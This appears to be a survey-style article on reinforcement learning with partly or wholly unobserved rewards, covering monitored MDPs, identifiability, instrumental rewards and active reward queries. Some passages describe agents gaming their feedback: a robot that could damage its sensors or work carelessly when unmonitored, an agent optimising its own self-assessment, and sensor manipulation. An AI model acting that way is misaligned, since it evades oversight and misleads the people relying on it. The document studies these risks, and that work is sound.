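# Learning reward functions when the true reward is partly or wholly unobserved

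## What a reward is and how it can be hidden from the learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or robot, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Standard theory assumes that the agent receives a reward after every action and that the reward is correct.

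Outside games and simulators this assumption often fails. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, mention supervisors who run out of time, hardware that breaks down, and rewards that are available in training but not after deployment. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) adds missing data, censoring and delayed observation. In these cases the agent's behaviour can still be good or bad, but the agent has to learn which from whatever other evidence is available.

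### The standard model

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

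A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for acting: the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The value of a policy is its average return from a given starting state, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s]$. An optimal policy has the highest value, written $V^*$.

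The agent in an MDP sees the state $s$, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it sees only an observation $o$, which occurs with probability $O(o \mid s)$. For instance, a robot in a maze sees the corridor ahead and has to work out its position from everything it has seen and done so far.

An agent may also be unsure which environment it is in. Call one complete hypothesis about the environment a world, $w$: how the environment changes, what the true reward is, and what the agent gets to see. The agent starts with a prior probability $p(w)$ for each world. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

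$$p(w \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid w)\,p(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(h \mid w')\,p(w')}$$

Regret is the true reward an agent loses by comparison with an agent that knew the world from the start. In world $w$ it equals $V^*_w - V^\pi_w$, and expected regret averages this over the prior, $\sum_w p(w)\,(V^*_w - V^\pi_w)$. If the agent has to pay to see its rewards, the payments count as losses too. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the case of a fixed price $c$ and defines regret over $n$ rounds as

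$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t)\right]$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward obtained in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent paid to look and 0 if it did not. $R_t$ enters the sum whether or not the agent saw it.

### True reward, signal and objective

In a textbook MDP, the symbol $r$ stands for three things: the standard of good behaviour, the number the agent receives, and the quantity the learning algorithm maximises. When rewards can be hidden, these need separate names. The true reward is the standard of good behaviour. A signal is anything the agent sees that may carry information about the true reward, such as a number, a demonstration, a comparison or a label. The objective is what the algorithm maximises, often an estimate built from signals.

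*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the true reward, the signal and the objective all differ. A software agent writes a patch. The true reward is whether the patch works, which only a resource-intensive end-to-end test can establish. The signal is the agent's own assessment of the patch, which takes fewer resources. If an algorithm trains on that assessment, its objective is a high self-assessment, which favors working patches only to the extent that the two go together.

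Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward, where each reward is a single number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that, under their reading of the hypothesis, it holds exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms: the four classical axioms of expected utility and one about how a delay affects preferences. Some reasonable-sounding goals violate these axioms, such as maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another above a floor. Work on hidden rewards mostly assumes that a suitable reward exists.

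Bowling and colleagues also distinguish two readings of the hypothesis. In the first, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. In the second, the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does and who gives it a learning signal. Under the second reading, but not the first, the true reward can depend on something the agent cannot observe.

A small difference between the true reward and the objective can lead to a policy that performs badly under the true reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a process with three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a final goal with a large reward $M$. The agent must pass through the stepping stone to reach the goal, and after each visit to the goal it spends a very long time back in the common state. If the objective matches the true reward except that it assigns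 $M/20$ to the stepping stone, and the wait in the common state is long enough, the best policy under the objective is to stay on the stepping stone forever. The agent then receives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this process.

### Why an unobserved reward is not a zero

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates unobserved rewards with a household robot that does chores and gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. When the robot spills water on the floor while the owner is out, it observes no negative reward. The spill is still bad, because the owner's absence changes only what the robot sees. Parisi and colleagues use ⊥ to mark a step where the environment generates a reward but the agent doesn't see its value. A robot that treated missing feedback as approval would have a reason to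 work carelessly in unmonitored rooms, or even to damage the sensors.

Recording an unobserved reward (⊥) as 0 can make an agent overestimate its total reward. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three locations, A, B and C. In a round trip between B and C, the agent gets +1 one way and −1 the other, for a total of 0. Between A and B, it gets −10 one way and +2 the other, for a total of −8. On every move, the agent can ask to see its reward without penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as 0, it can travel between A and B and ask only on the +2 move. It then records a total of +2 per round trip, although the true total is −8.

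Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, made the same error on a three-by-three grid with penalty cells worth −10, a goal worth 1 and a deduction of 0.2 for each look at the reward. With ⊥ set to 0, the agent learned to walk across the penalty cells without looking and to look only where the reward was positive. Discarding the steps with unseen rewards also failed. The agent then looked on every move, since it had learned nothing about moving without looking. In a version where a button switched monitoring on and off, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off. All 100 repetitions gave these results. The grids are tiny, so the experiments show that the error can occur but not how often it would matter in practice.

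Three better-known difficulties resemble an unobserved reward. One is sparse reward, where nearly every step earns 0. In chess, for example, one can assign 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. The 0 a player receives in mid-game is the correct value. Nonzero rewards are hard to find, but the agent sees every reward it receives. Feedback can also be plentiful while important rewards stay hidden. In an experiment in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), every empty tile of a grid gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from a large coin, but the rewards for the coins are invisible until the agent presses a button. An agent that assumes the best about unseen rewards values a small coin as highly as the large one, and takes the small one because it is closer. To find out which coin is worth more, it has to press the button first, even though that seems wasteful.

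The penalty for the spill could also be treated as a delayed reward, but only if the owner comes home and finds the floor wet. If the water dries first, or the robot spilled it where the owner never looks, no penalty ever arrives. Even when one does, the robot has to work out which of its actions that afternoon caused it.

Finally, a hidden reward is different from a hidden state. The agent in a POMDP must infer its state, but in the standard theory it sees its rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing the state as partially observable in a POMDP and the reward as partially observable in a Mon-MDP. The household robot may know exactly where it is standing and how much water is on the floor, yet see no number that marks the spill as bad. A problem can have both a hidden state and a hidden reward.

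### How rewards come to be hidden

The settings that researchers study differ in who or what stands between the agent and the true reward.

- The agent may never see the reward at all, like a donor in Dominica whose gift to a malaria charity saves a life in Africa, an example from the essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*.
- It may see a reward only after a query, an action by which it asks to be shown one, usually at a cost.
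- A monitor, a process with its own states and dynamics, may decide whether the agent sees the reward, so that the agent has to press a button or wait until the owner is home (the monitored MDP of Parisi and colleagues).
- The agent may see a number on every step that is sometimes false, because a sensor is faulty or a human rater has made a mistake.
- Another person may know the reward and reveal it only indirectly, either as a demonstrator whose behaviour is the evidence (inverse reinforcement learning) or as an evaluator who picks the better of two attempts (a choice that researchers often describe with the Bradley–Terry model).
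- Rewards may be on record for only some situations, as in the experiments of *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025), where some recorded runs include rewards and the others show only how the states changed.

### The two-task example

A small problem is enough to compare these settings. In each of 100 rounds, an agent chooses between task A and task B. One task is always worth 1 and the other is always worth 0. Task A is the valuable one in world $w_A$, and task B is the valuable one in world $w_B$. Each world has prior probability one half.

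Suppose first that the agent sees no evidence of any kind. Say it chooses A in $N$ of the 100 rounds. Its total true reward is $N$ in world $w_A$ and $100 - N$ in world $w_B$, and the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}N + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - N) = 50$$

$N$ drops out, so no policy does better than any other on average. Choosing A every time earns either 100 or 0, while alternating between the tasks earns exactly 50. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn 100, so the expected regret is 50 under every policy.

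If the agent instead sees its true reward after every round, it guesses in the first round, is right half the time, and knows the answer from then on. Its expected total reward is $0.5 + 99 = 99.5$, which leaves a regret of 0.5. Seeing the reward therefore raises the expected total by 49.5.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has seen, does not solve the problem. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that this leaves the expected total unchanged but alters the regret. With no evidence, each task has an expected value of one half in every round. The comparison agent also earns 50 when measured by these values, so the regret appears to be zero even though the agent still misses 50 units of true reward.

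### What it means for a reward to be identifiable

A true reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. In the two-task example this means asking which data would separate $w_A$ from $w_B$. Bayes' rule, written as odds, gives the test:

$$\frac{p(w_A \mid h)}{p(w_B \mid h)} = \frac{p(h \mid w_A)}{p(h \mid w_B)} \times \frac{p(w_A)}{p(w_B)}$$

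Data change the odds only if they are more probable in one world than in the other. A list of the tasks the agent chose is equally probable in both, so the odds stay at one to one even after a million rounds. Observing a single true reward is enough to tell which world is the actual one. A gauge that indicates the valuable task correctly 60% of the time also identifies the reward, but more slowly. Each reading multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ in favour of the task it indicates, so once A has ten more readings than B, the odds are about 58 to 1 in favour of A.

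But suppose the gauge has an even chance of being wired backwards. A long run of readings in favour of A then fits a correct gauge in $w_A$ and a reversed gauge in $w_B$ equally well, and more readings do not help. Wang uses such pairs of worlds, which have reversed outcomes but look alike until somebody checks a result. Evidence from people has the same weakness. If a person who knows the answer picks A, that is evidence for $w_A$ only if we assume the person wants the reward.

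For larger problems, Kazemipour and colleagues define the corresponding set as every world that has the same states, transitions and monitor as the real one and differs only in rewards the agent can never see. If the agent can observe every reward, the real world is the only member.

Often the data narrow the reward down without fixing it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable: several reward functions fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. This may do no harm. If all the agent learns is that A is better than B, the values could be 1 and 0, or 10 and 0, or 5 and 4, and it should choose A in each case. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, state the general form of this equivalence.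 Rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent if, for some positive number $\lambda$ and some bounded function $\Phi$ of the state,

$$R_2(s, a, s') = \lambda R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The factor $\lambda$ only changes the units of the reward. In the discounted sum of rewards over an endless run, the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ term from each step cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ term from the next. The only $\Phi$ term left is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions, so the same policies are best under both rewards.

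The choice of unit matters once the agent has to weigh the reward against a cost on a fixed scale. If the valuable task is worth 1 per round, an agent with no evidence gains 49.5 by learning which task it is, so a check that costs 5 is worth buying. If the task is worth 0.01 per round, the gain is about 0.5 and the agent should not buy the check. An agent can choose between the tasks knowing only that A is better than B, but to decide whether to buy evidence, it also needs to know how much better.

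## Which hidden rewards can be learned at all

An agent can learn about a hidden reward only if the reward affects something the agent could observe. Suppose two worlds produce the same observations whatever the agent does, but the best action in one is the worst in the other. The agent chooses its actions using only its observations, so it acts the same way in both worlds and can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. This holds for any learning algorithm and any amount of data.

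### Two worlds with the same data

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a small example with three states: a starting state $s_0$ with reward ½, a good state $s_+$ with reward 1 and a bad state $s_-$ with reward 0. The agent has two actions, $a_+$ and $a_-$. In one possible world, $a_+$ always leads to the good state and $a_-$ to the bad one. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent sees the same blank observation after every action. It knows everything about the problem, including the reward of each state, except which of the two worlds it is in.

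No mistake here is permanent, since a single step leads from the bad state to the good one. But the agent never finds out which step that is. From the second state onwards, every action earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so if the worlds are equally likely, every policy averages ½ per step. With discount factor $\gamma$, the expected total is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{against}\qquad \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

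for an agent that knows the world. At $\gamma = 0.99$ these come to 50 and 99.5, and the expected regret is 49.5 under every policy. The two-task example without evidence is the same problem, with 100 rounds in place of discounting.

A good prior still helps. If world $w_A$ has probability 0.8 in the two-task example, an agent that always chooses A earns 80 on average over 100 rounds. But nothing the agent observes changes its 4 to 1 odds, so if the world is in fact $w_B$, it keeps choosing A and earns nothing.

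Wang proves a version of the argument for learners that can buy evidence. The learner trains for many episodes and then delivers a policy $\hat\pi$. During training it receives ordinary reports, including a proxy, which is a cheap signal that may be biased. It can also pay for audits, each of which reveals one hidden event, and for verified outcomes, each of which reveals the true result $Y$ of an episode, a number between 0 and 1.

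Take two worlds $M$ and $\bar M$ in which the reports and audit replies have the same probabilities under every policy. Suppose that the outcomes are reversed, so that $Y_{\bar M} \le 1 - Y_M$ in every episode, and that the best achievable value is the same number $V^\star$ in both. Then every learner that buys no verified outcomes satisfies

$$\max_{W \in \{M, \bar M\}} \mathbb{P}_W\left\{\mathrm{Reg}_W(\hat\pi) \ge V^\star - \tfrac12\right\} \ge \tfrac12$$

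where $\mathrm{Reg}_W(\hat\pi)$ is the regret of the delivered policy in world $W$.

The proof first shows that every policy is bad, with regret at least $V^\star - \tfrac12$, in at least one of the two worlds. The outcomes in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so any policy's two values do too, and its two regrets add up to at least $2V^\star - 1$. At least one regret is therefore $V^\star - \tfrac12$ or more. The learner's observations have the same distribution in both worlds, so it outputs each policy with the same probability in both. The probability that it outputs a policy that is bad in $M$ and the probability that it outputs one that is bad in $\bar M$ then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is at least one half.

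In the two-task example, let the outcome be the share of the 100 rounds in which the agent picks the valuable task. Then $V^\star = 1$, and in at least one world the learner misses the valuable task in at least 50 rounds with probability at least one half. A learner that tosses a coin once and sticks to the result meets this bound exactly, because in each world it misses the valuable task in all 100 rounds with probability one half and otherwise never misses it.

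Collecting more proxy readings and audit replies does not change the bound. Wang adds that verification is unnecessary where the reports or audits already identify the outcome, as a gauge does when the agent knows how it is wired. Otherwise the learner needs at least some verified outcomes. In Kosoy's example, verification is impossible because no experiment can distinguish the two worlds. Similar reasoning underlies the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupt rewards, which covers reward signals that may be false.

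### Why the expected reward is not a substitute

One tempting repair, mentioned earlier, is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$\mathrm{E}R(h) = \mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid h]$$

For any fixed policy, averaging these conditional averages over all histories gives the overall average of $R$. The substitution therefore changes neither the expected total nor the best policy, so it does no harm if the agent only has to act well given its prior.

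Regret does change, because it involves a comparison agent that knows the world and chooses the best policy for it. That puts a maximum inside the average over worlds, and in general

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_w^\pi \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathrm{E}R(h_t)\right] \ne \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_w^\pi \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

The two rewards agree on average over the worlds, but not within each world. On the left-hand side, the comparison agent knows how the world behaves but has to compute its rewards without using that knowledge.

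Measuring regret by expected reward instead of true reward can also hide the reward lost to learning. Suppose that in the two-task example the agent can give up 5 units of reward before the first round to check which task is valuable. An agent that does this and then always picks the right task ends up with 95. A comparison agent scored by expected reward also has to make the check, even though it already knows the result, because without the check each task counts as ½. It also ends up with 95, so the measured regret is 0. A comparison agent scored by true reward skips the check and picks the right task 100 times, so the regret is 5.

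Kosoy adds that a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation than one that uses the structure of the original problem, because the expected reward depends on the whole history and can be a complicated function of it.

### States defined by what the agent could observe

The good and bad states in Kosoy's example differ only in their names and the rewards the model gives them. Nothing the agent could ever see depends on which one it is in. Kosoy compares this with a donor who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that would be exactly the same without it. The malaria donor in Dominica may never see the people in Africa either, but someone could go and find out how they are.

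The proposed solution is to attach rewards to states that are defined by their observable consequences. Kosoy calls these instrumental states. An instrumental state is a complete list of predictions: for every sequence of actions the agent might take, it gives the probability of each sequence of observations. Formally, let $A$ be the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations, both finite. There is only one zero-step instrumental state, since with no steps there is nothing to predict. An instrumental state for $n+1$ steps gives, for each action, the probability $\lambda_o$ of each observation $o$ and the $n$-step instrumental state $\theta_o$ that follows it:

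$$\mathrm{IS}_{n+1} = \prod_{a \in A}\left\{(\lambda_o\theta_o,\ \lambda_o)_{o \in O} \ :\ \theta_o \in \mathrm{IS}_n,\ \lambda_o \ge 0,\ \sum_{o}\lambda_o = 1\right\}$$

Each $\theta_o$ is multiplied by its probability, so the state that would follow an impossible observation contributes nothing. Letting $n$ go to infinity gives the full set $\mathrm{IS}_\omega$.

With two actions and two possible observations, a one-step instrumental state is a pair of numbers giving the probability of the first observation after each action. All such pairs fill a square.

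Kosoy proves two properties that make the definition useful. If two instrumental states give the same predictions under every policy, they are the same state. Under every policy, a weighted average of two instrumental states, $p\mu + (1-p)\nu$, behaves exactly like a lottery that puts the agent in $\mu$ with probability $p$ and in $\nu$ otherwise.

In the three-state example, $s_0$, $s_+$ and $s_-$ all correspond to a single instrumental state, in which the agent sees blanks forever. A function of instrumental states must give all three the same value, so it cannot assign them rewards of ½, 1 and 0.

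### Why the reward must be affine

An instrumental reward function, in Kosoy's terms, is a continuous affine function $R: \mathrm{IS}_\omega \to \mathbb{R}$. "Affine" means that it respects averages:

$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

A simple example shows why the reward needs to be affine. A lamp lights up either red or green when someone first presses its button, and keeps that colour afterwards. Either somebody tossed a coin yesterday to set the colour, or a device inside the lamp tosses the coin at the first press. No experiment with the lamp can tell these cases apart, so they are the same instrumental state. Suppose a lamp set to red is worth 1, while a lamp that is set to green or still undecided is worth 0. The lamp set yesterday is then worth ½ on average and the undecided one 0, so the reward depends on a difference that nobody can observe. Requiring the reward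 to be affine removes the problem by making the undecided lamp worth ½. The average is used because of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that consistent preferences over lotteries amount to maximising an expected value.

Continuity means that the distant future matters less and less. For any margin of error, there is a number of steps $n$ such that predictions for the first $n$ steps determine the reward to within that margin. A reward that is 1 if a light ever comes on and 0 if it never does is not continuous, because however long the agent has seen the light stay off, it may still come on at the next step.

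### Every such reward can be estimated by an experiment

The same class of rewards has a second definition, in terms of experiments. An experiment is a policy that can stop, and that does stop with probability 1 in every environment. When it stops, the agent computes a bounded score $r(h)$ from the history $h$ of the experiment. The average score in environment $\mu$ is

$$R_{\pi r}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}[r(h)]$$

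Kosoy's first theorem is that the two definitions agree. The average score of any such experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. Conversely, for every continuous affine reward with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 whose average score equals the reward. Each score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the reward, though it can lie well outside the reward's range.

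The proof of the converse constructs the experiment. In the earlier square example, the reward could be the average of the two probabilities. The agent cannot measure both, because its first action changes the state, so it tosses a coin to choose an action and scores 1 if it sees the first observation and 0 otherwise. Its average score equals the reward. For a general reward, the construction starts with an approximation that depends on only a few steps and adds a series of corrections, each of which looks further ahead. The agent picks one of these terms at random, favoring larger ones, and runs the experiment for that term. Scaling the scores to make up for the random choice widens their range to between −2 and 2.

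The estimate refers to the state at the start of the experiment, which the experiment may destroy. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants paperclips and has a closed box of scrap metal. Levers on the outside move manipulators that shape the metal, and sounds from the box give only hints of what is happening. Mice inside the box also cause damage. The agent can open a shutter and look in, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin whatever they have made. It can therefore learn which lever movements produce paperclips, but to have any paperclips it must keep the shutter closed most of the time.

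Kosoy calls a reward semi-instrumental if it depends on the agent's history as well as on the instrumental state. The agent can estimate these rewards by experiment too, but only while it remembers its history. For any policy and any prior, some semi-instrumental reward makes that policy optimal, such as one that rewards the agent for having followed the policy so far. We therefore can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from knowing only that it maximises some semi-instrumental reward, so Kosoy considers rewards that depend only on the instrumental state a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

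### How quickly the agent can learn

An agent earns less while it runs an experiment to estimate the reward. Kosoy's second theorem bounds the total loss when the agent sees the state $s$ at every step but does not know the transition function $T$. Consider a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It knows the rule that turns facts about the world into rewards, and it sees the position, size and colour of every ball. But it does not know whether gold or silver is heavier, so it cannot tell whether it is sorting the balls correctly. It can find out by weighing a ball.

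The theorem states that there is a constant $C$, the same for all problems, and a family of policies, one for each discount factor, whose expected regret $\mathcal{R}(\gamma)$ satisfies

$$\limsup_{\gamma \to 1}\ \frac{\mathcal{R}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_{\text{MB}}+1)(D_{\text{RVO}}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}} \ \le\ C$$

Regret here is a loss per step, on a scale where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The other quantities are as follows.

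- $1-\gamma$ measures how short-sighted the agent is. It looks ahead roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the bound applies in the limit where this horizon becomes very long.
- $t_{\text{est}}$ is the expected length of the experiment that estimates the reward, in the worst case over states and environments.
- $\tau$, the maximal bias span, is the most total reward that an optimal agent can lose by starting in the worst state rather than the best.
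- $D_{\text{MB}}$, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, measures how many reward functions are possible. If it takes about $(1/\epsilon)^D$ functions to approximate all of them to within $\epsilon$, the dimension is $D$. For a finite set of possibilities it is 0.
- $D_{\text{RVO}}$, the Russo–Van Roy–Osband dimension, measures how far knowledge of the reward carries over from some states to others. It is the length of the longest sequence of states in which each one can still hold a surprise: two possible reward functions nearly agree on all the earlier states but differ on this one.

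These dimensions come from Kosoy's earlier essay *Dimensional regret without resets*, which proves that $D_{\text{RVO}}$ is at most the number of states and at most the number of pairs of possible functions. For a robot that considers only two possibilities, that gold is heavier or that silver is heavier, $D_{\text{MB}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{RVO}}$ is at most 1. The robot can learn which is heavier from one accurate weighing, so its actual regret can be far below the bound.

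The policy in the proof is a form of posterior sampling. The agent samples a hypothesis about the world according to its current probabilities, then acts for a random number of steps, $T$ on average, as if that hypothesis were true. It then runs the experiment on whatever state it is in, updates its probabilities and samples again. Because the number of steps varies, the agent tests the states it spends time in.

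The choice of $T$ explains the cube root. Running an experiment every $T$ steps causes a loss of about $(\tau + t_{\text{est}})/T$ per step. Not knowing the reward causes a loss of about $\sqrt{xT}$, where $x$ is the part of the bound that contains the two dimensions and the discount factor. This second loss grows with $T$ because longer gaps mean fewer experiments. The two losses are equal when $T$ is about $\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\text{est}})^2/x}$, and each is then about $\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})\,x}$.

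When the agent does not have to run experiments to learn its reward, the corresponding bound in *Dimensional regret without resets* has a square root instead of a cube root. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the bound takes a horizon four times as long with a square root and eight times as long with a cube root. Kosoy proves only an upper bound, so hidden rewards may not be this much harder to learn. The formula also leaves out a second term, which shrinks faster but depends on how complex the possible transition functions are. Kosoy warns that this term may matter in practice, since realistic models can have exponentially many states.

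The theorem assumes that $\tau$ is finite, which rules out traps. Suppose a robot can fall into a pit where it earns 0 forever, while outside it could earn 1 per step. The loss from starting in the pit grows without limit as the horizon gets longer, so $\tau$ is infinite. A finite $\tau$ means that in every world the agent considers possible, the long-run reward per step is the same from every starting state, so no experiment can do lasting damage. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for a robot that might break itself or its only scale. It also does not cover problems in which the state is hidden, which Kosoy left for later work.

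### Rewards that depend on what happens after the agent is gone

Death is usually a trap, and it also makes reward harder to define. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot whose goal is to keep a person alive. The robot should block an assassin's bullets with its body if that is the only way to stop them, even though it will be destroyed. The value of this sacrifice depends on what happens to the person afterwards, which the robot will never observe.

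Instrumental states assume an endless sequence of observations. One could add a special observation that the agent receives only after its death, at every step. All deaths would then lead to the same instrumental state and so have the same reward, whether or not the person survived. Or one could treat the dead agent as a ghost that still observes the world but can no longer affect it. For example, an agent that watches a room through a camera might expect the video to continue after it is shut down. The reward could then depend on events after the agent's death, but Kosoy considers this too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour.

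A third option is to stop requiring that the agent be able to learn, and require only that it maximise expected reward under its prior. Many dead states can then look the same but have different rewards, like the good and bad states in the three-state example. The bodyguard can judge the value of its sacrifice from what it already believes. Kosoy points out that this approach guarantees nothing in any particular environment and that finding the best policy is computationally intractable.

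Kosoy's most developed remedy is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an advisor who knows about some of the traps. Rewards after the agent's death could then take any values, while rewards during its life would still depend only on the instrumental state, and the agent would need a known safe way to estimate them. The advice makes up for the missing observations because, if the advisor chooses differently in worlds where sacrifice is worthwhile, those choices are evidence about whether the agent is in such a world. Kosoy expects that a regret bound can be proved under assumptions like these but does not prove one. The agent would also help to shut itself down if the advice was compatible with a reward that favours shutdown.

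### Carrying a reward from one model of the world to another

Even a reward that the agent could observe may lose its meaning when the agent changes its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the goal would then no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent might manipulate them.

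De Blanc's method translates the states of the new model into states of the old one. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one, and $U$ the utility function on the old states, which serves as the reward. A map $\phi$ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the utility of a new state is the average of $U$ under that distribution. A second map, $\phi^{-1}$, goes from old to new and need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model be used to predict what happens in the other. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. Both models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution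 is from another, and searches for the maps that minimize the total.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five positions. The best result of ten searches matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent's goal therefore remained the right-hand end, as expected. If its goal had been the old third position, the same map would give the new fourth position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5.

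This is a very small test, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models. The method also requires both models to have a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions.

Instrumental rewards avoid the translation step. Every state of every model implies predictions about observations, so it corresponds to some instrumental state and already has a reward. But somebody still has to specify the reward, which people find easier within one familiar model. There are many ways to extend that reward to all instrumental states. Kosoy suggests choosing the extension with the shortest description, meaning the shortest program for the experiment and its scoring rule, but leaves the question open. Kosoy also sees no reason why de Blanc's maps should produce a reward that respects averages.

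*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later paper by Kosoy and Appel, addresses both problems. It assigns value to the computations that the physical world carries out, rather than to physical states or observations. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. The same computations can appear in any model of physics, so the agent's goal still applies when its model changes. The value of a computation also does not depend on whether the agent can observe it.

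The drawback is a restriction that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Roughly, an agent can never prefer that the universe carry out fewer computations. Suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences of a red room and a green room. It must then consider having both experiences at least as good as having one, and it cannot consider any experience worse than none. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for such a selfish agent, and the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome for any agent under this principle. People can easily imagine worse outcomes, and Kosoy has called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents new definitions that remove the restriction.

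Kosoy and Appel's theory allows an agent to value things it can never observe, but it gives the agent no new evidence about them. If two worlds differ only in computations that leave no observable trace, the agent still has to rely on its prior. Kosoy and Appel had not proved improved regret bounds when they published the theory.

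## Rewards the agent must pay for or find a way to see

In many practical problems, an agent doesn't have to rely on its prior, because someone can pay to find out what the reward was. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments. Having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 for each additional patient, and after 200 patients the treatments look almost equally good. Whether the trial should continue depends partly on this cost, which the standard model doesn't include.

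### Paying for a look

Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier set out the simplest version of this problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. In each round the agent chooses an action and decides whether to query its reward. A query shows the reward for that round but carries a fixed penalty $c$, which the regret formula given earlier counts as a loss.

Suppose a query in the two-task example always shows the correct reward. An agent that queries in the first round earns ½ on average in that round, pays $c$, and then picks the valuable task 99 times. Its expected total is $99.5 - c$, compared with 50 if it never queries, so querying is worthwhile when $c$ is below 49.5. If the agent first queries in round $k$, its expected total is $100 - k/2 - c$, so each round of delay lowers the total by ½.

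Krueger and colleagues argue that whenever the agent only has to choose between actions with fixed average rewards, the best strategy is to query for a number of rounds and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't query starts the next round with the same knowledge and one fewer round in which to use it, so a query that wasn't worth its cost before still isn't. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove that an agent loses nothing by keeping to such two-phase strategies, even when some actions cost more to observe than others.

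### Why paying for rewards slows learning

Active reinforcement learning without states is a case of partial monitoring, a family of problems in which the learner never sees its losses directly. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes partial monitoring as a game over $n$ rounds. An adversary secretly fixes an outcome for each round, and the learner picks an action in each round. One table gives the loss for every combination of action and outcome, and a second gives the feedback. The learner knows both tables but sees only the feedback. To fit active reinforcement learning into this game, we list every action twice, once with a query and once without. The feedback for the version without a query is always blank.

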